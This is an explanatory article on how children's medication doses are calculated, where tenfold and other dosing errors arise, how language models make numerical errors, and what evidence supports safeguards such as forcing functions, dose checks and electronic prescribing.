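# Catching numerical errors by language models: what the evidence on children's medication dosing supports

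## How a child's dose is calculated and how a language model produces a number

Adults take many medicines in a standard dose. For a child, the prescriber usually calculates a weight-based dose, which is a set number of milligrams of the drug for each kilogram the child weighs. Someone has to do this calculation for every patient, and a misplaced decimal point gives the child ten times the dose needed or a tenth of it. Hospitals have spent decades looking for ways to catch such errors. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pose a similar problem because people ask them for numbers and act on the answers, some of which are wrong in similar ways.

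For example, a prescriber treating a 12 kg child's fever with paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) might choose a dose of 15 mg per kilogram, which is 15 × 12 = 180 mg. The liquid for young children contains 120 mg in every 5 mL, or 24 mg per mL, so the child needs 180 ÷ 24 = 7.5 mL. *Weight-based Dosing of Paracetamol in Children* (2024), from Ireland's health service (HSE), lists the same volume for a 12 kg child. Without the decimal point, the volume becomes 75 mL, which contains 1,800 mg, or 150 mg per kilogram.

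The UK medicines regulator's *Drug Alert Class 4* (2019) reported a tenfold error in a printed leaflet for paracetamol given into a vein. The leaflet's dosing table for health professionals listed the maximum volume for babies of 10 kg or less as 75 mL instead of 7.5 mL.

### Where a wrong number can enter

The calculation is short, but an error can occur at any of seven points: the choice of rule, the weight, the unit, the arithmetic, the concentration, the transcription and the measuring.

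Two accepted dosing rules can give different doses for the same child. In *Paracetamol* (2011), the UK regulator described dosing by weight as standard in hospitals but not always practical for parents, who follow the age bands on the packet. The current bands in the NHS's *Paracetamol for children* are 5 mL up to 23 months and 7.5 mL from the second birthday. A 12 kg child of 23 months gets 5 mL by age and 7.5 mL by weight. Neither dose is a mistake, so anyone checking it has to know which rule produced it.

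An error in the weight carries through every later step of the calculation. The same child weighs about 26.5 pounds, and if someone enters that number in a field meant for kilograms, the dose comes out as 16.6 mL even if the arithmetic is correct.

Confusing units causes larger errors. The solution for infusion contains 10 mg per millilitre, so an order for 75 mg calls for 7.5 mL, and a nurse who reads the 75 as millilitres gives ten times the dose. *Injectable paracetamol in children* (2013) traces tenfold overdoses to this confusion, and HPRA's *Paracetamol 10 mg/ml Solution for Infusion*, a safety sheet on the Irish regulator's site, warns that most reported cases involved infants and newborns. In *Medication errors involving intravenous paracetamol in children*, Vincent, Thompson and colleagues (2024) reviewed calls to the UK's poisons service from 2008 to 2021. Of the 266 children involved,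 45 had received a tenfold overdose and 87.1% of the full group had no symptoms. In 64 cases the child was overdosed by being given the drug both by mouth and by vein, though each dose may well have been calculated correctly.

The dose a child receives also depends on the strength of the liquid. Paracetamol for older children comes at 250 mg in 5 mL, and 7.5 mL of that holds 375 mg, about twice what the 12 kg child should have. The UK regulator's *Class 4 Medicines Defect Information* described twelve batches of the stronger liquid whose barcode identified them as the weaker one. The printed label was correct, so in this case reading it was more reliable than scanning the barcode. Paracetamol drops can be stronger still, up to five times as concentrated as syrup, according to *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children*.

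Transcription means copying a number that is already right. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* examined 21 error reports from a neonatal intensive care unit and found six decimal errors, three in the order and three in the programming of an infusion pump. In one of them, the order for norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, was 0.03 mL an hour, but the pump was running at 0.3 mL an hour. A correct volume can still be measured wrongly if the syringe is faulty. TGA's *Children's Panadol Baby Drops syringe*, an Australian safety alert, warned parents about syringes with incorrect markings.

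In a hospital, different people carry out these steps. The prescriber decides which dosing rule and weight to use and writes an order for 180 mg, now often electronically. A pharmacist reviews the order and supplies the bottle. A nurse converts 180 mg to 7.5 mL, draws it up and gives it. At home, a parent does the nurse's part. *Medication prescribing errors and associated factors at the pediatric wards*, a study from an Ethiopian hospital, notes that errors are most frequent in prescribing and administration, the first and last steps. *Global Prevalence and Associated Factors of Medication Errors in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients* cites estimates that children suffer medication errors up to three times as often as adults.

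A check can only catch errors made before it. A pharmacist who sees an order for 1,800 mg beside a weight of 12 kg has a fair chance of stopping it. But if the order correctly reads 180 mg and the nurse later mistakenly draws up 75 mL, the pharmacist's review comes too early to catch the error.

### How a language model writes a number

A language model produces a dose the same way it produces a sentence. It splits the text it receives into short pieces, called tokens, computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next piece, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. A calculator stores 180 and 24 as quantities and divides them by a fixed procedure before displaying any digits, but a language model has no such procedure unless someone supplies one.

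Language models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, while Google's Gemma 3 treats each digit as a separate token. Under GPT-5's scheme, 180 is one token and 1800 is two, 180 and 0, so a tenfold overdose is the correct answer plus one extra token. In a model that writes digit by digit, 7.5 and 75 first differ at the second token, which is either a decimal point or a 5. Training makes the wrong token unlikely, but no step in the procedure rules it out.

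Children learn to add and multiply from the right, carrying as they go, whereas a language model writes the leftmost digit first. The review *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) lists this difference among the causes of poor arithmetic. Many current models reduce the difficulty by writing out intermediate steps. Once a model has written "15 × 12 = 180", later tokens can build on that result, but if it mistakenly writes 1,800, they will build on the error just as readily.

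Researchers partly understand what happens inside a model before it produces each token. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older version of Anthropic's Claude, added 36 and 59. Two computations ran in parallel, one finding the rough size of the answer and the other its exact last digit, and their results combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. An explanation that a model gives afterwards is therefore not a record of its calculation, and a person who checks the explanation has not necessarily checked the calculation.

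Other work suggests a similar division of labour. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identified separate circuits for separate digit positions and confirmed their role by interfering with them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that different kinds of language model learn to represent numbers through patterns that repeat at different intervals. A pattern that repeats every ten helps determine the last digit but can't distinguish 5 from 15, so patterns that repeat less often represent the number's size.

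If size and digits come from partly separate computations, many wrong answers should be close to the right one, and in plain multiplication they are. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplications to do without a calculator. The most accurate model got 60.8% right. Another, Qwen3.5-2B, missed by only 1.1% on average when it was wrong. On the child's 180 mg dose, that would be an error of about 2 mg, too small to notice or to matter.

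Those problems, however, contained whole numbers and no units. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) tested five systems on word problems posed in two equivalent forms, such as a length given in metres and then in centimetres. Four of the systems lost less than three percentage points of accuracy when the units changed. The fifth, Mistral Small 4, fell from 98.0% to 69.9%, and 265 of its answers were wrong by an exact power of ten. A model can evidently get the digits right and still misplace the decimal point, which in dosing is much more dangerous than getting a digit wrong.

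Bie and colleagues found a similar error in larger models. They asked the models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits each without showing their working. Most mistakes were either carrying errors or misalignments, in which the model added the numbers as though one had been shifted by one or more digits. These two types made up 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those by GPT-5. Doses have far fewer digits, and newer models have since replaced both of these, so the result is better evidence of what kinds of errors models make than of how often they make them.

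The best current models rarely make these slips. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested models on calculations from radiotherapy and medical imaging, again without tools. Of the 2,100 answers from the four best models, three had a radiation dose wrong by a factor of ten.

### Giving the model a calculator

Developers can have a program do the arithmetic instead of the model. Ming, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding*, trained models to read a patient's notes, select the formula and write a short script, which an ordinary interpreter (a program that executes code) then runs. For the 12 kg child, the script would contain the line `15 * 12 / (120 / 5)`, which the interpreter always evaluates to 7.5. If the model wrote `12 / 5` instead of `120 / 5`, the interpreter would always return 75, ten times the correct dose.

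*Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) splits a clinical calculation into choosing the formula, extracting the values from the notes and doing the arithmetic, which it hands to code. This protects against one of the seven points at which a child's dose can go wrong, and the gain is real. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) found that once the model has extracted the right values, running code resolves most of the remaining errors, although dosage answers were still sensitive to unit conversion and rounding.

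Ming and colleagues also report that their models still wrote scripts with wrong coefficients and conversions after training. Their paper includes an example of a faulty script, perhaps unintentionally. The patient's notes describe a white man of 73, but the script uses an age of 49 and the coefficient for a Black patient, a mismatch that an interpreter can't detect.

A model that runs code to calculate a dose also has to copy the result into its text. Bie and colleagues tested a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It still made some errors, either because it had not used the tool or because it copied the tool's answer wrongly, as a nurse might when transcribing a dose.

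### Four remedies, and how to score a check

People disagree about how best to prevent harm from wrong numbers. Some would block errors with software that refuses an order without a weight or makes it impossible to enter 75 mL. Some would have a second person or program calculate the dose without seeing the first result. Others would compare the dose with stored lower and upper limits and warn when it is out of range. Still others would use a more accurate calculator, because they think a model that does its arithmetic with code and hardly ever errs leaves few errors to catch.

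A second calculation and a range warning both pass judgement on a finished number, and both can be wrong in two ways. The detection rate is the share of wrong results that a check flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct results that it flags. Suppose that a hospital puts 10,000 doses through a check, that 100 of them are wrong, and that the check has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The counts, invented for illustration, are these:

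| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correct doses | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

A nurse or prescriber who receives an alarm sees only the cases in the first column. Of those 585 alarms, 90 (15%) are for real errors. This share is the positive predictive value. It equals *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the proportion of doses that are wrong, so it depends on how common errors are as well as on the quality of the check. For the same check, 95% of alarms would be correct if half the doses were wrong, but fewer than 2% would be if one dose in a thousand were wrong.

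For this reason, tests tend to overstate how well checkers work. Nusrat also had the 12 models judge a colleague's finished results, half of which contained a planted error, and then estimated what share of their alarms would be correct if only 1% of calculations were wrong. For seven of the models, the share was at most 9%. For the five strongest, the estimates varied widely, from 20% to 100%, because each model had judged at most 150 correct results, so two or three more or fewer false alarms would change the estimate a great deal.

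## Why dosing errors happen in children

Estimates of how often hospital prescriptions for children contain an error range from about one in 200 to two in three. *Global Prevalence and Associated Factors of Medication Errors in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients*, a 2026 paper by researchers in China, combined 61 studies from 29 countries or regions. It estimated that errors occurred in 28% of prescriptions and 32% of administrations (occasions when someone gives a child a dose), and that 54% of the children experienced at least one error.

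These averages need careful reading because the studies' results varied so much. I², the share of the variation between studies that goes beyond what chance would produce, was 99% for all three estimates. When studies differ that much, the standard method of pooling gives a small study almost as much weight as a large one. The reviewers' own counts add up to 35,016 faulty prescriptions out of 247,056 (14%) and 14,939 faulty administrations out of 259,936 (just under 6%). A single study of intensive care in the United States supplied 238,540 of the 259,936 administrations, and its error rate was 3.2%. The pooled 32% is closer to an average of studies than an average of doses, and the rate in any one hospital could be far from it.

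### What the rates count

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an error. *Medication prescribing errors in a pediatric inpatient tertiary care setting*, a Saudi study, found 1,333 errors in 2,380 orders (56%), even though it counted an omission only if the order lacked a dose, route or frequency. Other researchers also counted a missing weight or prescriber's name. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Prescribing errors in children* cites a British study in which incomplete prescriptions made up 41% of the errors and inappropriate abbreviations another 24%. Such faults can lead to a wrong dose, but the number on the prescription may well have been right.

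At least four of the 35 prescribing studies in the 2026 review assessed whether doctors had used antibiotics appropriately. By that standard, a correctly calculated dose of an antibiotic that the child didn't need is an error. But these studies did little to raise the average, since it was 27% in the studies of other prescriptions alone.

Reported error rates depend on the denominator as well as the definition of an error. Kaushal, Bates, Landrigan and colleagues, in *Medication errors and adverse drug events in pediatric inpatients* (2001), examined 10,778 orders for 1,120 children at two American teaching hospitals. Starr (2001), in *Protecting your patients from medical errors*, gives their count as 616 errors, which is 5.7% of orders, or 55 errors for every 100 admissions. A rate per patient also rises with the number of prescriptions each patient has. If each prescription independently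 had a 10% chance of being wrong, a child with ten prescriptions would have a 65% chance of at least one error.

In the 2026 review, children on three or more medicines had 2.12 times the odds of an error compared with children on one or two. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. More medicines may make the work harder, but they also give staff more chances to make a mistake. If every medicine had the same 10% chance of an error, a child on four would have about 2.2 times the odds of a child on two. Hospital stays of more than five days had an odds ratio of 1.94, which may also reflect more chances for a mistake rather than harder work.

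Errors were also more likely with intravenous doses than with oral ones, and this difference is harder to explain away. The odds ratio was 6.86, and although it comes from only four studies, the lowest ratio among them was 3.36. If 20% of oral doses involved an error, an odds ratio of 6.86 would mean that 63% of intravenous doses did. For an intravenous drug, someone often has to calculate the dose, dilute the product, prepare it and set the flow rate, and an error can happen at each step.

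### Errors that could do harm

Most of the 616 errors that Kaushal and colleagues found posed little danger. The researchers classed 115 as potential adverse drug events, errors that could have harmed the child but did not, because someone caught them or the child tolerated them. They judged 18 of these possibly life-threatening, 52 serious and 45 significant. Drugs injured children 26 times, but the researchers considered only five of those injuries preventable. According to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which supported the study, 79% of the potential adverse drug events arose when the doctor ordered the drug, and 34% involved an incorrect dose.

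Potential adverse drug events were three times as common in hospitalised children as among adults in a similar study. Later writers have often turned this into the claim that children suffer three times as many medication errors, and the 2026 reviewers cite Kaushal's paper for a version of it. But Kaushal told Starr that the overall error rate was the same in children and adults. More of the errors in children could do harm. Newborns in particular have less physical reserve to withstand an error, and young children can't tell a nurse that a dose looks different from the last one or that they feel strange after taking it.

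The study has limits. KFF Health News' *Children More Vulnerable to Potential Adverse Drug Events Than Adults, Study Finds* notes that both hospitals were academic and that the researchers did not try to detect wrong choices of drug. Doctors at both hospitals still wrote orders by hand. Reviewers judged that computerised ordering with automatic checks could have prevented 93% of the potential adverse drug events, and that pharmacists on the wards could have prevented 94%. These figures are opinions about past cases in which neither remedy had been tried.

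The errors that are most important for a dose check to find are rare. Thirty-four per cent of 115 is about 39 potentially harmful dose errors, or one in every 276 orders. A check that flags 90% of wrong orders and 5% of correct ones would have a positive predictive value of 52% if all 616 errors counted as wrong, but about 6% if only those 39 did. A hospital that judged the check by the first figure would overestimate how often an alarm prevents harm.

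### Tenfold errors

Tenfold errors are rarer still, so studying them takes many years of records. Doherty and McDonnell (2012), in *Tenfold medication errors*, searched five years of safety reports at a children's hospital in Toronto. Of 6,643 reports about medicines, 252 described a tenfold error, roughly one for every 1,600 days children spent in the hospital, and 22 of those described harm. Morphine appeared most often, followed by heparin, which prevents blood clots. Almost 30% of the errors would have given the child a tenth of the intended dose. Such underdoses are especially dangerous with drugs for infections, and a check with only an upper limit would miss them.

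The leading sources of error were wrong dose calculations and wrongly programmed infusion pumps, and problems with decimal points and zeros often contributed. Starr describes a newborn who died after a pharmacist read an order for ".5 mg" of morphine as 5 mg. She recommends always writing a zero before the decimal point and never writing one after a whole number, because a reader who misses the point in 5.0 sees 50. The letter U, short for "units", can also look like a zero. Patient Safety Solutions' *10x Dose Errors in Pediatrics* (2012) reports Doherty and McDonnell's observation that many infusion pumps have the zero, the decimal point and the "enter" key close together, so a nurse can easily press two at once. Electronic prescribing systems, which might have blocked such errors, failed to stop many of them.

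Staff or families caught 123 of the 252 errors (49%) before they reached the child. Patient Safety Solutions' *More 10x Dose Errors in Pediatrics* (2021) reports that pharmacists or nurses caught most of these, and that doctors, patients or relatives occasionally did. A US government summary of the paper credits pharmacists alone with catching nearly half of the errors, but that is probably the share caught by everyone together. More than a third of the errors happened when someone was giving the drug, after any pharmacist's review.

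In Wales, Tse and Tuthill found 50 errors of tenfold or more over three years, 43 of them overdoses. Patient Safety Solutions reports that 33 of the 50 involved children under five and many involved liquid medicines. Five children suffered temporary harm, and all recovered. The researchers estimated the rate at one error per 3,797 admissions and called this a minimum.

A medication error is reported only if someone notices it and takes the time to write it down. In *Paediatric medication incident reporting*, Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues measured how often this happens by auditing records at two Australian children's hospitals and watching nurses give medicines. The audit found 11,302 prescribing errors, of which staff had reported 36, about three in a thousand. Of these errors, 2,224 were potentially serious; staff had noticed 26% of them and reported 25 of them. The observers also saw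 2,883 errors in giving medicines, 144 of which harmed a child. Staff reported none of these.

The true number in Toronto must be higher than 252, but multiplying that figure by 300 to correct for underreporting would be wrong, because a tenfold overdose is probably easier to notice than an ordinary error. The 49% that people caught in time is almost certainly too high, because people know about the errors they intercept, while an uncaught error enters the database only if somebody discovers it later. Some reports also contain too little detail for researchers to work out what went wrong. This was true of 10 of the 21 reports in *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, the study of newborn intensive care described earlier.

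### Why a wrong dose can look right

Adults receive most drugs in a narrow range of doses, so a nurse who handles a drug every day learns what a normal dose looks like. Children's weights range from less than 1 kg to more than 100 kg, as *Knowledge and Perception of Paediatric Drug Dosing* notes, and the correct doses vary with them. At 15 mg per kilogram, a 4 kg baby needs 60 mg of paracetamol. A tenfold error would make that 600 mg, which is the correct dose for a 40 kg child, so someone who sees only the drug and the dose would have no reason to question it.

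The volume of a tenfold overdose is also often too small to look wrong in a child. A nurse giving an adult ten times the usual dose may have to open many packets, which can alert them to the mistake, although one patient still took 38.5 tablets as a single dose. For a small child, the whole overdose may fit into one syringe, which EMSC Innovation and Improvement Center's *Key Points on Medication Errors* lists among the reasons for tenfold errors in smaller children. The Pharmaceutical Journal gives the example of 15 mL of intravenous paracetamol, which is less than a third of a 50 mL vial but could be a tenfold overdose for a 2 kg newborn.

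Hospitals stock many drugs in adult strengths, so staff must dilute them or use only a small part of the container for a child. Relias Media's *Joint Commission warns of pediatric medication errors, urges action* describes newborn twins who received adult-strength heparin instead of the product a thousand times weaker that nurses use to keep intravenous lines clear. The correct volume for a child can also vary widely with the drug's concentration. *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children* gives the dose of adrenaline for resuscitation as 0.01 mL per kilogram of the 1:1,000 solution into a muscle, or 0.1 mL per kilogram of the 1:10,000 solution into a vein. For a 12 kg child, that is 0.12 mL of the first or 1.2 mL of the second, and each contains 0.12 mg. A nurse who mistakenly draws up 1.2 mL of the stronger solution gives ten times the dose, even though 1.2 mL is the recommended volume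 of the weaker one.

*Weight-based medication errors in children*, a report by England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, describes another case in which an adult-strength product played a part. Felicity, a four-year-old weighing 15.2 kg, needed 100 units per kilogram of dalteparin, also a drug against blood clots. A junior doctor correctly calculated 1,520 units and rounded it to 1,500. He then selected a ready-filled adult syringe of 15,000 units in the electronic prescribing system, meaning to change the dose afterwards, but forgot. Felicity received five doses of 15,000 units over a weekend and had a bleed in the brain.

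The pharmacist first thought the dose was high and looked it up, but saw the "15" and missed the extra zero. Several nurses remarked on the size of the dose but accepted it because the pharmacy had approved it, the doctor had added a note mentioning a discussion with the blood specialists, and very ill children on that ward sometimes received doses outside the reference book's range. A nurse eventually found the error after noticing an unfamiliar box in the medicine cupboard.

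A dose that looks right for a child's recorded weight can still be wrong if that weight is wrong. Bailey, Gaunt and Grissinger (2016), in *Update on Medication Errors Associated with Incorrect Patient Weights*, analysed 1,291 incident reports from Pennsylvania, about a quarter of them involving children. In 300, someone had confused pounds with kilograms, which makes a dose either 2.2 times the correct amount or less than half of it. In 87, someone had estimated the weight wrongly. Where the reports gave both the estimated and actual weights, the estimate was usually off by more than 10%. Only 11 of the 1,291 reports described harm, one of them to a child.

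In one of the reports, a nurse changed a premature baby's recorded weight from 0.58 kg to 6 kg and corrected it within the same minute. The pharmacy still prepared a potassium chloride dose for a 6 kg child, about ten times too much, and a double check before the nurse gave it did not catch the error. The baby's heart slowed dangerously, and staff had to resuscitate the child.

Weights also go out of date. An infant can have a growth spurt within three weeks. Starr quotes a hospital pharmacy director who often saw children in the emergency department whose fever hadn't responded to paracetamol because no one had increased the dose for several months. These children were gradually underdosed without anyone making a calculation error. According to Relias Media, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has recommended weighing every child at each admission and recording the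 weight in kilograms.

Interruptions and time pressure are also plausible causes, but the evidence for them is weaker. Felicity's pharmacist normally recalculated such doses by hand but did not do so that day, while trying to make up lost time in a noisy office. The Pharmaceutical Journal cites research suggesting that most prescribers make calculation errors when distracted. It also cites a study of one children's intensive care unit that divided prescribing into 30 smaller tasks. One study in the 2026 review linked nurses' errors to interruptions by mobile phone. The reviewers found no clear effect of night shifts. They estimated an odds ratio of 1.52, but the data were compatible with anything from 0.41 to 5.60.

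### Slips and mistakes

People who study human error distinguish slips from mistakes. In a slip, the plan is right but the person carries it out wrongly, for example by calculating 7.5 mL and drawing up 75 mL. In a mistake, the plan itself is wrong, and the person may carry it out perfectly. Felicity's doctor made a slip. He had found the right rule and the right dose, and all he failed to do was type it in. (Specialists often call a forgotten step a lapse, but the plan was sound, which is what matters for choosing a safeguard.)

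The Pharmaceutical Journal describes a doctor who prescribed the antibiotic flucloxacillin for a three-day-old baby at 62.5 mg four times a day, copying the details from another doctor's prescription. The reference book gives 25 mg per kilogram twice a day for babies under a week old. If the baby weighed 3 kg, the correct dose would be 75 mg twice a day, or 150 mg daily, but the prescription came to 250 mg daily. Each prescribed dose was smaller than the correct one, so anyone who checked only the single dose would have missed the overdose.

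Some dosing errors begin with a misreading. The same article warns that a prescriber asked for 20 mg per kilogram per day in divided doses may write 20 mg per kilogram twice a day. A 12 kg child would then get 480 mg a day instead of 240 mg, even though the arithmetic is correct. Other errors come from applying a sound rule to a patient it doesn't suit. For a 12-year-old who weighs 70 kg because of obesity, 15 mg per kilogram comes to 1,050 mg of paracetamol, but the article lists even 1 g as an overdose for such a child.

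The difference between slips and mistakes matters because a safeguard can work well against one and poorly against the other. Software that multiplies the dose per kilogram by the weight prevents slips in the multiplication, but it will still give a wrong dose if the dose per kilogram is wrong. A second person who repeats the calculation is unlikely to misplace the same decimal point, but to catch a mistake, that person has to choose the dosing rule again from the reference book, since starting from the first prescriber's plan will lead to the same wrong dose. Whether a dose-range check catches an error depends on the error's size. A tenfold slip will put the dose outside almost any sensible limits, but the doubled dose from a misread instruction may fall within them.

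None of these studies shows how many dosing errors are slips and how many mistakes. Kaushal and colleagues did not look for a wrong choice of drug, which is one of the most common forms a mistake could take, and Doherty and McDonnell collected only tenfold errors, most of which are likely to be slips. Incident reports probably make mistakes look rarer than they are, because a colleague can easily recognize a misplaced decimal point as an error but may assume the prescriber had reasons for a wrong plan.

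## The case for making the wrong dose impossible to enter

Many specialists in medication safety assume that anyone who prescribes or gives enough doses will eventually get one wrong, however careful they are. They conclude that hospitals should change their software, equipment and stock to make a wrong dose difficult or impossible to give, and rely less on staff noticing errors. When Felicity was prescribed her tenfold overdose of dalteparin, the pharmacist and several nurses noticed that the dose was large but let it through. On this view, the main problem was that the menu offered an adult syringe for a four-year-old, and urging staff to take more care would not fix that. If the software had hidden that syringe for small children, the doctor could not have chosen it.

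### The ranking of safeguards

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit organisation affiliated with the research body ECRI, ranks safeguards by how little they depend on people's attention and memory. The 2026 version, in ECRI's *Implement High-Leverage and Layered Risk-Reduction Strategies Using ISMP’s Hierarchy of Effectiveness*, runs from most to least effective:

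| Level | Safeguard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Forcing functions | A feeding-tube syringe that does not fit an intravenous line |
| High | Barriers and fail-safes | Tubing that stops the flow when a nurse takes it out of the pump |
| High | Automation and computerisation | Barcode scanning before a nurse gives a drug |
| Medium | Standardisation and protocols | Ready-made orders, metric weights only, standard concentrations |
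| Medium | Redundancies | An independent double check |
| Medium | Warnings, reminders and checklists | A pump warning that staff can dismiss |
| Low | Rules and policies | A written policy on identifying patients |
| Low | Education | Training for new staff |
| Low | Available information | Dosing charts on emergency trolleys |
| Low | Appeals to be more careful | A reminder to read the label |

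A forcing function is a design feature that prevents an action until a condition is met. For example, ISMP advises hospitals to set up their software so that nobody can change the route on an order for vincristine, a cancer drug that is given into a vein and is usually fatal if injected around the spinal cord. Training ranks low because people forget what they seldom use and may not remember a rule they know at the moment they need it. ISMP accepts that the strongest safeguards take the most money and planning, and it recommends combining several levels.

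Some hospitals now use such rankings to judge their own work. *Using the hierarchy of intervention effectiveness to improve the quality of recommendations* describes a Canadian centre that aimed to raise the share of "system-focused" recommendations in its incident reviews from 16% to 30%. This target tracks the type of recommendation, not whether fewer patients come to harm as a result.

### The evidence for the ranking

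The argument for this order rests mostly on how the safeguards work. A tired nurse may forget last year's training but still can't connect a syringe to an intravenous line it doesn't fit. ISMP's article cites no trials. The National Academies' *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007) reviewed the strategies of ten organisations and found that most of their proposals were based on expert opinion.

Official rankings also disagree with one another. The *Event Investigation and Analysis Guide* from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) puts standardised equipment and processes among the strongest actions, alongside forcing functions. So does the Minnesota Department of Health's *Mistake Proofing Intervention Effectiveness Hierarchy*, which lists double checks among the weakest. In its own examples, ISMP places a double check before a nurse gives a high-risk drug at the medium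 level, but a rule that two pharmacy staff must check every preparation for a child at the low level.

Koeck, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Interventions to Reduce Medication Dispensing, Administration, and Monitoring Errors*, divided studies of safeguards in children's care into those in which a hospital had replaced or redesigned something and those that relied only on weaker measures such as training, guidelines and warning signs. Errors fell significantly in six of the seven studies with such a change (86%) and in eight of the 13 without one (62%). With so few studies, chance could easily produce a gap that large. The reviewers report a p-value of 0.23, and the usual two-sided test on their counts gives about 0.35.

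The studies were weak, since 17 of the 20 compared errors before and after a change without a control group. Four of the six successful redesigns also came with training, guidelines or extra checks. The other two were a workflow system in a hospital pharmacy, which reduced dispensing errors from 9.8 to 8.2 per 10,000 doses, and an electronic reminder about vaccinations, which ISMP would class as an alert and rank in the middle. The difference in study length does favour redesign, because studies that included it ran for a median of 49 months, against four months for the rest, so the gains from training had much less time to fade.

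Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, question whether safeguards should be ranked by type. They classified 42 safeguards planned by teams in four NHS hospitals, and 35 fell into the category that a widely used ranking treats as weak. That category included measures as different as training, a trolley stocked for treating sepsis, and less noise during important tasks. They argue that a safeguard's effect depends on how well it fits the hazard and how well staff carry it out. If an error happens because people don't know a procedure, teaching them may work better than buying equipment.

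This is a good objection, but it weakens the ranking more than the idea behind it. It gives hospitals a reason to ask which slip a particular block prevents, but no reason to prefer a reminder to a block when both address the same slip.

### How the blocks work

An obvious forcing function is software that refuses a weight-based order if no weight has been entered. That won't help the 12 kg child if someone enters 26.5, the weight in pounds. *Weighing All Patients in Kilograms* (Stone, 2026), the position statement of the American Emergency Nurses Association, therefore calls for scales that display only kilograms and send the reading wirelessly to the patient's record. Many American hospitals haven't done this. ISMP's consultants still find scales that let staff switch between units, according to ECRI's *Take Action on the Top Five Themes Identified During ISMP Consultations*.

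Stone attributes about 25% of wrong-dose errors in Pennsylvania to confusion between pounds and kilograms. This probably overstates the problem. In one of her sources, Bailey and colleagues found a similar share (23%), but only among errors that involved a wrong weight. Stone gives no figure for how many errors kilogram-only scales prevent.

Two other safeguards spare the prescriber from typing numbers. An order sentence is an order with the dose, route and frequency already filled in, which the prescriber picks from a menu. A dose calculator multiplies the amount per kilogram by the recorded weight. With both, a prescriber could select paracetamol by mouth at 15 mg per kilogram for a 12 kg child and get 180 mg, without the risk of misplacing a decimal point. If the recorded weight is wrong, the calculated dose will be wrong too, and code that does a language model's arithmetic has the same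 limit. Koeck and colleagues include a study of a simpler version, a standard order form for severe allergic reactions in a Canadian emergency department. Dosing errors fell significantly, but the number of charts with any error hardly changed, from 18 of 30 to 16 of 29.

Standardising concentrations can mean that a ward stocks only the weaker paracetamol liquid, so nobody there can draw up the stronger one by mistake. Ten Spanish neonatal units and a hospital pharmacy went further and adopted preparation protocols that left staff nothing to calculate. They also ran repeated training. Calculation errors fell from six to none, and inaccurate preparations fell from 53% to about 20% of the total. Koeck and colleagues class this protocol as a guideline, which puts it in the weak category, although it removed the calculation altogether. Liberati and colleagues criticise this kind of mismatch between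 an intervention and its category.

Some blocks are physical. Syringes with ENFit connectors, made for feeding tubes, don't fit intravenous lines, so a nurse can't use one to inject an oral medicine into a vein, but the syringe can still deliver ten times the right dose by the right route. Concentrated potassium chloride can stop the heart if injected undiluted, so many hospitals have removed it from general wards and have the pharmacy supply it ready diluted. That wouldn't have protected the premature baby described earlier, because the pharmacy prepared the excessive potassium dose from a wrong weight. Both mechanisms are hard to doubt, but we lack a measure of how much harm they prevent overall.

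Infusion pumps can store limits for each drug and either refuse a rate outside them or only warn about it. One American children's hospital introduced pumps and syringes with stored drug information along with five other measures, including barcode scanning and double checks. Koeck and colleagues report that harmful medication errors there fell from 85 to 22 per quarter over about three years. The comparison starts from the worst quarter, which makes the drop look larger, and nobody can tell how much of it was due to the pumps.

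### The Sydney trial

An electronic prescribing system combines several of these safeguards. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, tested one at a children's hospital in Sydney. In this stepped-wedge trial, nine wards in eight groups switched from paper one group at a time, in random order, so the researchers could compare wards that had switched with wards still using paper. The software had order sentences, dose calculators, dose-range limits and drug-interaction warnings. Staff could not easily bypass it, because once a ward had switched, the pharmacy could not dispense a drug, and a nurse could not give it, unless someone had entered the order.

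Pharmacists from outside the hospital reviewed 35,260 orders, including a sample from a year later. The table gives errors per 100 orders. The percentages are changes compared with paper orders, adjusted for differences such as the children's ages, so they don't exactly match the raw rates.

| | Paper | First 70 days | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clinical prescribing errors | 14.5 | 17.6 (+5%, not significant) | 11.7 (−36%) |
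| Potential adverse drug events | 3.7 | 4.9 (+62%) | 3.4 (−7%, not significant) |
| Wrong doses | 6.7 | 7.7 (+22%) | 6.0 (−21%) |
| Duplicate orders | 1.5 | 2.7 (+82%) | 2.3 (+48%) |

The researchers planned the trial expecting errors to fall by 60%, but errors did not fall overall in the first 70 days. Procedural errors, such as incomplete or unclear orders, fell immediately by 35%, while errors that could have harmed a child became more common. Staff had completed compulsory training, but in interviews they described inexperience with the software and trouble using paper and electronic charts side by side.

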